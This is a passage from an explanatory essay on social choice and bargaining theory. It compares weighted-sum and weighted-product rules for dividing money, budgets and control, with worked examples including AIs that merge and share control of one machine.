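where *n* is the number of stakeholders and ε is a small positive number. This takes a fraction ε of the total weight and shares it equally. With three people and an ε of 0.03, nobody's weight can fall below 0.01. The last column of the table shows how much this changes:

| Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Carol's weight | Bob's money | Bob's money with a minimum weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
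| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | $50 | $50 |
| 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 | $95 | $72 |
| 0.9998 | 0.00019 | 0.00001 | $95 | $50.43 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Any amount | $50 |

Both paths now lead to an even split. The size of ε determines how gradual the change is. If ε is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, raising Bob's weight from 0 to 0.001 while Carol's stays at 0 increases his share from $50 to about $92. Letting ε shrink to zero gives a tie-breaker that splits the money evenly when both weights are zero, but the jump returns.

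The repair also means that nobody can have a weight of zero. If Alice and Bob divide $100 and ε is 0.02, Bob gets $1 even if he has no claim. If eight more people with no claim join them, each of the nine gets 20 cents, so their combined share rises to $1.80. StrivingForLegibility welcomes this minimum, arguing that anything we count as an agent probably deserves some weight, and suggests that a rule like this might lead a superintelligent AI to leave humanity the Milky Way even if it took the rest of the observable universe.

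A minimum weight doesn't prevent a jump when Bob's benefit per dollar falls to zero. In the earlier example, where each dollar gives Bob *r* units of utility, maximising the equal-weight product gives him $50 however small *r* is, as long as it's positive. When *r* is zero, Bob gets zero utility from every division, so the product is always zero and all divisions tie. The natural remedy is to leave Bob out of the calculation, but then Alice's share jumps from $50 to $100. The equal-weight sum doesn't jump here, because it already gives Alice everything whenever *r* is below 1.

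### Moving the disagreement point

The product also responds to changes in what people would get without an agreement. Suppose Alice would then get *d*₁ dollars and Bob *d*₂, with a total below $100. Maximising the weighted product of their gains gives each of them that amount first and then divides the rest in proportion to their weights, so Alice receives

*d*₁ + ψ(100 − *d*₁ − *d*₂)

In *How to Add Apples and Pears*, Danthine and Navarro (2010) extend this link between the weighted product and a proportional division of the surplus to bargainers who use different utility scales.

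If the weights are equal and both fallbacks start at zero, raising *d*₁ by $10 increases Alice's share from $50 to $55. If her weight is 0.1, her share rises by $9, from $10 to $19. If it is 0.9, her share rises by only $1. A better fallback therefore raises a person's share most when their weight is small, but on a straight frontier like this one, the share never rises by more than the fallback does.

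This smoothness depends on the fallback changing smoothly, which it may not. Suppose a court would award $80 to whichever of the two had the slightly stronger claim, and legal costs would use up the rest of the $100. With equal weights, they settle at $90 for the likely winner and $10 for the other. If new evidence makes the other claim slightly stronger, $80 moves from one person to the other, even though the weights and the money available are the same.

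*A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (Babaioff and Feige, 2019) considers this problem for flatmates who are assigning rooms and can pay each other. If they don't agree, they might draw lots for the order in which they pick. Suppose Bob values the large room at $100 and the small one at nothing, while Alice values the large room at $100 and the small one at $99.99. Whoever picks first takes the large room, so Alice expects $99.995 from the draw and Bob expects $50. The best arrangement gives Bob the large room, and maximising the product with equal weights means he pays Alice about $25.

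If Alice's value for the small room rises by two cents, to $100.01, she prefers it to the large room and would pick it without being paid. Bob can then count on the large room without an agreement, so the two-cent change cuts his payment to her from $25 to zero.

Babaioff and Feige propose a different rule for sharing the gains. They prove that, under a condition that room-sharing satisfies, the rule's outcome changes continuously wherever the disagreement utilities do. The outcome may still jump where those utilities jump, so replacing the weighted product with this rule doesn't necessarily prevent jumps.

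The weighted sum avoids this problem by ignoring zero points. If Alice's weight is 0.51, she gets the whole $100 whether Bob could have had nothing or $60 without her. In the second case, Bob would be better off walking away. We could restrict the sum to divisions that leave nobody below the disagreement point, which would give Alice $40 and Bob $60. But then Bob's share would rise or fall dollar for dollar with his fallback, and swapping the weights would still move $40 from Alice to Bob.

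### When spending jumps but utilities don't

Even where the product's conditions hold, they make people's utilities continuous, and several policies can produce the same utilities. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, give an example with four donors and four projects. Suppose each donor contributes $100 and values only the money that goes to projects they approve of:

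| Donor | Approves of | Utility if *a* and *b* get $200 each | Utility if *c* and *d* get $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *c* | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | *a*, *d* | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | *b*, *c* | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | *b*, *d* | 200 | 200 |

Both budgets maximise the product, and so does every mixture of the two. The usual uniqueness proof allows this because it shows only that one combination of utilities is best, and all these budgets give that combination. Brandl and colleagues prove that these utilities change continuously with the donors' contributions as long as every contribution is positive.

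A small change in preferences can then redirect all the money. If donor 1 values each dollar for *a* at 1.01 instead of 1, the only best budget gives $200 each to *a* and *b*. If donor 1 values each dollar for *c* at 1.01 instead, the only best budget gives $200 each to *c* and *d*. The whole $400 goes to different projects, but in both cases donor 1 has a utility of 202 and the others have 200. The switch hardly matters to the donors, though it could matter a great deal to people who work for the projects. To take account of them, we would have to include their utilities in the product.

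Spending itself is continuous under some kinds of preferences. In *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024) study rules that combine people's ideal budgets into one. They call a rule continuous if a small enough change in the reported ideals changes every part of the final budget only slightly. They want this property because people may be unsure of their exact ideals and combining them can introduce errors.

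They prove that maximising the equal-weight product is continuous if people have Leontief utilities, where a person's utility is the smallest fraction of their ideal amount that any category receives. Someone who wants 20 per cent for parks and 80 per cent for roads has a utility of 0.5 if parks get only 10 per cent, however much goes to roads. With these preferences, any two different efficient budgets give at least one person a different utility, so there is no equivalent of the four donors' tie.

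In one of their examples, two people agree on 80 per cent for the first of three categories, but one wants the rest to go to the second and the other to the third. Maximising the product gives the categories about 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7 per cent, so each person has a utility of 5/6. If the first person's ideal changes from 80 and 20 per cent to 82 and 18, the budget changes to about 68.0, 14.9 and 17.0 per cent.

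The proof takes some care because these utilities can jump. If someone wants 0.02 per cent for a category and it gets 0.01 per cent, their utility is at most 0.5, however tiny the amounts. If their ideal share falls to zero, the category no longer affects their utility. The budget stays continuous because an efficient budget never gives a category more than the largest share anyone wants for it, so its funding approaches zero as everyone's ideal share does.

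Brandt and colleagues also show that the product is the only continuous rule for these preferences under which no group can gain by misreporting its ideals and every group has influence in proportion to its size. They have to assume continuity separately, because a rule can discourage misreporting and still jump. Suppose there are one person and two categories, and the rule gives the whole budget to the category the person wants to fund more. If they want the budget to be as close as possible to their ideal, they have no reason to lie, but the entire budget switches when their ideal share for a category passes 50 per cent.

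## Whether the jumps matter to the people concerned

When an error in the weights sends the $100 to Bob instead of Alice, the weighted total hardly falls, but Alice loses the full $100. An official with the power to impose the rule may not mind. But if Alice and Bob must agree to the rule first, or can leave when they dislike the result, the risk of such a loss may prevent the rule from taking effect.

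### Weights that both people can accept

Suppose that without an agreement Alice and Bob would fight over the $100 in court, which would cost $40 and leave them with $30 each. Neither will accept a rule that gives them less than $30. The table shows which weights give both of them at least $30. As with the earlier curved frontiers, each person's utility is the fraction of the money they get, raised to the power 1/*q*, so a *q* of 1 means linear utility.

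| Rule | Weights for Alice that both accept |
|---|---|
| Sum, *q* = 1 | Only 0.5, and only with a suitable tie-breaker |
| Sum, *q* = 1.01 | 0.498 to 0.502 |
| Sum, *q* = 1.1 | 0.481 to 0.519 |
| Sum, *q* = 2 | 0.396 to 0.604 |
| Product, any of these values of *q* | 0.3 to 0.7 |

The last row is calculated from utility measured from zero dollars. If the product instead uses only gains above $30, both people can accept any weight between 0 and 1.

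StrivingForLegibility's objection that no weights in the sum suit both people therefore holds when the frontier is straight and weakens as the frontier curves. It fails when a compromise is a corner of the frontier. For example, if the options are (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10), putting any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on one person's utility, and the remainder of 1 on the other's, gives both people 6.

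Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, ran into the same problem while studying how two parties, such as a couple or two countries, could share control of one machine. The weights in a sum can select a side of the frontier but not a point on that side, and some of those points may leave one party worse off than having no agreement. Critch suggests altering the utilities very slightly so that the frontier curves. This remedy has limits. In the second row of the table, where *q* is 1.01, nobody's utility changes by more than 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two people would have to agree on a weight within 0.002 of one half.

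The sum does better if people choose a rule before they know which trade-offs they will face. In the earlier case of two equally likely problems, both people expected 2 under the sum but only 1.25 if they waited and then maximised the product, so both could accept the sum in advance. But the agreement has to be binding, because whoever loses will want to leave once they know the trade-off.

### A merger that one side refuses

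In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared cooperation between AIs to cooperation between companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Companies that merge avoid some of this work, but then have to make sure that the combined company's managers serve its owners. Dai suggested that two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utilities. They would check its design once and then hand over all their resources to it.

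Less than two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described two AIs that would refuse such a merger. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. Each has a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its preferred item, and 0 otherwise. An even split would therefore give both a utility of 0.

Suppose a merged AI could achieve the paperclip goal with a probability of 0.98 or the staple goal with a probability of 0.96. If it maximises the sum of the two utilities with equal weights, it will make only paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it has no reason to join. Lowering the paperclip AI's weight to just below 0.495 reverses the choice, and then the paperclip AI has no reason to join. If the merged AI instead maximised the product of the utilities with equal weights, it would toss a fair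 coin between the goals, which would give the paperclip AI an expected utility of 0.49 and the staple AI 0.48.

Dai concluded that AIs that represent groups may not follow standard decision theory, which never ranks a lottery above all of its possible outcomes. A common reply is that the two AIs could first toss a coin and then build an AI that maximises the winner's utility. That AI would follow standard decision theory, and both sides could accept the toss.

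The coin need not be fair. Suppose a war would give the paperclip AI a 40 per cent chance of reaching its goal and the staple AI a 30 per cent chance, with a 30 per cent chance of ruining both. Any toss that gives the paperclip AI a 41 to 69 per cent chance of winning is then better for both than fighting.

The reply shows that the two AIs can cooperate, but it doesn't make the sum a good description of what they want together. As a pair, they prefer the toss to either outcome, which violates independence. The toss must also be binding, or the loser could go back to fighting. The AIs could ensure this by handing over their resources first and having the new AI make the toss. Critch similarly assumes that the machine can choose at random between complete plans at the start and then keep to its choice.

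Tossing a coin between two single-minded AIs can also miss a good compromise, just as averaging the extremes gave (5, 5) when (6, 6) was available. The toss is useful only when a lottery between the extremes is the best the two sides can do.

### Paying into a common fund

People can leave most easily when taking part is voluntary. Brandl and colleagues, whose four-donor example showed that spending can jump while utilities stay the same, begin with an Italian programme that lets taxpayers direct 0.5 per cent of their income tax to one non-profit organisation of their choice. In 2017 more than 10 million people took part, and the programme paid out more than 300 million euros.

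Many of these taxpayers would presumably be happy to support any of several organisations, but the form lets them name only one. If they could list all the organisations they approve of, the government might find a division of the money that everyone prefers. But if it added up, over all taxpayers, the amount going to organisations each one approves of, and maximised that total, it would normally give everything to the organisation with the most approvals. Anyone who thought that organisation wasn't worth funding would then have a reason to stop taking part.

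In the model Brandl and colleagues use, each donor chooses how much to contribute and reports how much a dollar for each project is worth to them. A donor's utility is the total value to them of the dollars spent. The rule maximises the product of these utilities, each raised to the power of that donor's contribution.

In one of their examples, two donors contribute $1 each. Donor 1 values a dollar for project *a* at 1 and a dollar for project *b* at 0. Donor 2 values them at 1 and 3. If *x* is the amount spent on *a*, the product is

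*x*(*x* + 3(2 − *x*)) = *x*(6 − 2*x*)

which is highest when *x* is 1.5. We can compare this with maximising the sum, and with each donor giving a dollar directly to their favourite project:

| | Spent on *a* | Spent on *b* | Donor 1's utility | Donor 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $0 | $2 | 0 | 6 |
| Product | $1.50 | $0.50 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Separate giving | $1 | $1 | 1 | 4 |

Maximising the sum puts donor 1's dollar into a project that donor 1 considers worthless, so donor 1 would do better to leave and fund *a* directly. If we maximise the product instead, donor 1 gains by joining. We can also treat donor 1's dollar as going entirely to *a* and donor 2's as going half to each project, so nobody pays for a project they consider worthless. Brandl and colleagues prove that such a division always exists when the product is maximised.

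Their main theorem is about the incentive to contribute. If a donor adds a dollar to the fund, spending on projects the donor finds acceptable rises by at least a dollar. It may rise by more, because the rule can redirect other people's money too.

The last row of the table shows a limit of this guarantee. Donor 2 gets 3 under the product but would get 4 if both donors gave separately. The theorem guarantees an extra dollar for projects the donor finds acceptable, but not necessarily for the donor's favourite.

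Brandl and colleagues show that no efficient rule can always make contributing at least as good as giving to one's favourite. Their proof uses three donors who contribute $1 each. Suppose each values a dollar for their own favourite project at 1.9, a dollar for a shared project at 1, and a dollar for anyone else's favourite at 0. The argument has three steps:

1. An efficient budget funds at most one favourite. If it funded two, moving a dollar from each to the shared project would cost those two donors 1.9 each and give them 2 each. Call a donor whose favourite gets nothing "the third donor".
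2. Before the third donor joins, the budget likewise leaves out one of the other two favourites. The donor who wanted it must still get at least 1.9, and can get it only from the shared project. So that project already receives at least $1.90, which gives the third donor 1.9 for free.
3. Contributing must add another 1.9 for the third donor, making 3.8. All of this has to come from the shared project, but the fund contains only $3.

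We could also keep maximising the sum but spend each donor's money only on projects that donor accepts. According to Brandl and colleagues, this restores the incentive to contribute but is not always efficient. With the two donors above, it gives the same result as separate giving.

Jumps can also affect whether people take part. In the two-donor example, suppose donor 2 values a dollar for *b* at 1.99 instead of 3. Maximising the sum then puts both dollars into *a*, which gives donor 1 a utility of 2. If donor 2's value rises to 2.01, both dollars go to *b* and donor 1 gets nothing. Maximising the product would move only about one cent in response to the same change. Donor 1 could therefore willingly contribute to a sum-maximising fund one year and have good reason to leave the next because donor 2's tastes changed slightly.

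Under either rule, people can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences. Brandl and colleagues concede that donors can gain under the product by pretending to dislike popular projects. In the original example, if donor 2 claims that *a* is worthless, maximising the product allocates $1 to each project and donor 2's true utility rises from 3 to 4. They cite a theorem by the economist Aanund Hylland that every efficient rule has this weakness unless it lets one person decide everything.

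Jumps can make small lies more profitable, though. If donor 2 values a dollar for *b* at 2.01, donor 1 can redirect the whole fund when the sum is maximised by claiming that a dollar for *a* is worth 1.02 instead of 1. The same exaggeration doesn't change the allocation that maximises the product, because it only changes the unit of donor 1's utility.

### When the weights move

How often people experience a jump depends on how close the weights are to a tie and how much they move. Measurement error alone can cause one. Suppose Alice's true weight is 0.51 and survey estimates of it have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. About 31 per cent of the estimates will fall below 0.5, and two independent surveys will lead to different people getting the $100 about 43 per cent of the time. If we maximised the product instead, her share would typically differ by only $2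 or $3 between the two surveys.

If an agency repeats the survey and the division every year, the money will go back and forth. People who care only about their total over many years may not mind, since Alice will get $100 in about 69 per cent of years. It is worse for someone who has to hire staff or pay rent. Suppose that moving the grant from one person to the other wastes $20 of it. An agency that maximises the sum and looks one year ahead should count that cost. If Alice has the grant, the agency should move it to Bob only if

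(1 − φ) × 80 > φ × 100

which requires her weight φ to fall below 0.444. If Bob has it, her weight must rise above 0.556. Most of the reversals disappear, but whoever happened to receive the grant first keeps it.

Learning can also shift the weights, and the people concerned may want the resulting jump. Critch drops Harsanyi's assumption that everyone agrees about probabilities, and considers two parties who disagree but know each other's beliefs. They choose a plan for a machine that will make observations before it acts. An efficient plan must evaluate each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to the machine's observations.

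Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and she thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 while he thinks it is 0.5. If the event occurs, their weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.6 to 0.5 × 0.5. Rescaled to add to 1, they are 0.545 and 0.455, so Alice gets the whole $100. If it doesn't occur, the ratio is 0.5 × 0.4 to 0.5 × 0.5, which gives weights of 0.444 and 0.556, so Bob gets the whole $100.

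In effect, they have made a bet. By her own forecast Alice expects $60, and by his own forecast Bob expects $50, so neither expects less than from an even split and Alice expects more. The three best plans have these expected utilities:

| Plan | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to Alice | 100 | 0 |
| Alice if the event occurs, otherwise Bob | 60 | 50 |
| Everything to Bob | 0 | 100 |

Because the two people disagree, the frontier, which used to be straight, now has a corner in the middle. Maximising the weighted sum selects the bet for any starting weight between about 0.455 and 0.556, so a small error in the starting weights no longer changes the choice. Maximising the product of their expected utilities in advance, with equal weights, also selects the bet, so the final jump from one person to the other is not peculiar to the sum in this case.

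*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which both people expect to gain from an all-or-nothing split. Alice and Bob will share a cake, and each gets a utility of 20 from half of it and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If they agree to give the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27 instead of 20. A machine that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can't carry out this agreement. It cuts the cake in half if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever its colour.

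The size of the shift depends on the shape of the frontier as well as on how much the forecasts differ. If Alice and Bob's forecasts for a red cake were 0.6 and 0.5, seeing red would raise her weight only to 0.545, and they would still get half each. If they were instead dividing $100 and had square-root utility, then with the same forecasts Alice would get $59 if the event occurred and $39 if it didn't.

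Averaging beliefs, a different way to combine them, can make a merger unattractive. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 and can try one combination for $1, which it values at 2. Their guesses differ, and each is 90 per cent sure of its own. Acting separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying, more than the dollar's value of 2, so both try. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 0.45 and an expected value of 1.35, so it would try neither. The original AIs would therefore refuse to merge. By each AI's own beliefs, trying both guesses is better than trying neither, so a plan that met Critch's conditions would not give up on the safe.

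These bets are less attractive once the result is known. In the $100 example, Alice expects $60 and Bob expects $50, which add up to more than $100, so at least one of them has the odds wrong. Critch and Russell note that the benefits depend on both parties upholding the contract after the bet is settled. A good forecast changes the weights only because the parties would have agreed to this in advance, and it doesn't show that the forecaster has a greater need or a better moral claim.

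### Compensating the loser

A group can sometimes keep maximising the sum and still protect people from its jumps. Suppose an indivisible contract is worth $100 to Alice and $99 to Bob, and whoever gets it can pay the other in cash. Maximising the equal-weight sum gives the contract to Alice. If they share its value equally, she pays Bob $50. If its value to Bob rises to $101, he gets the contract and pays Alice $50.50. The contract changes hands, but each person's utility rises by only 50 cents.

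Chambers and Green (2004), in *Additive rules for the quasi-linear bargaining problem*, study a family of payment rules like Chambers's multi-utilitarian ones. They require people's final utilities to change only gradually as the problem changes, so that errors of measurement or judgement don't matter too much, though the decision itself can still jump.

Even Garrabrant accepts maximising the sum when people can pay each other at a fixed rate. But maximising the sum doesn't determine how much compensation to pay, and some payment rules leave people worse off than they would be without the arrangement.

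Babaioff and Feige show this with three students who are assigning rooms. With one choice of numbers for their example, the rooms are worth the following amounts:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | $900 | $100 | $0 |
| Student 2 | $800 | $200 | $0 |
| Student 3 | $0 | $400 | $600 |

If the students draw lots for the order in which they pick, students 1 and 2 each have an even chance of getting room 1 and an expected value of $500. Student 3 always gets room 3. Giving each student the room with their own number produces the highest total, $1,700, compared with an expected $1,600 from drawing lots.

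One well-known approach then sets payments so that no student would prefer another's room and payment. For example, whoever gets room 1 could pay $467, which the other two would share equally. Students 1 and 2 would end up with about $433 each, less than they expected from the draw, and student 3 would have $833. Student 3 would gain more than twice the total improvement despite contributing nothing to it. If student 1 instead paid student 2 $350, they would have $550 each, and student 3 would still have $600.

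Compensation also works only under conditions that many decisions don't meet. The winner must have enough money to pay, and a dollar must be worth about the same to both people, however much is paid. The group must know what each option is worth to each person, but anyone who expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate their loss. Babaioff and Feige assume that people report their values truthfully. The winner must also keep the promise to pay after getting what they wanted.

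Sometimes the winner has nothing suitable to offer the loser, as with Garrabrant's couple choosing a city. In Dai's example, the winning AI could give away up to 40 per cent of the universe and still reach its goal, but the loser needs 60 per cent, so a smaller share is worth nothing to it. The two AIs can usefully divide only the chance of winning.
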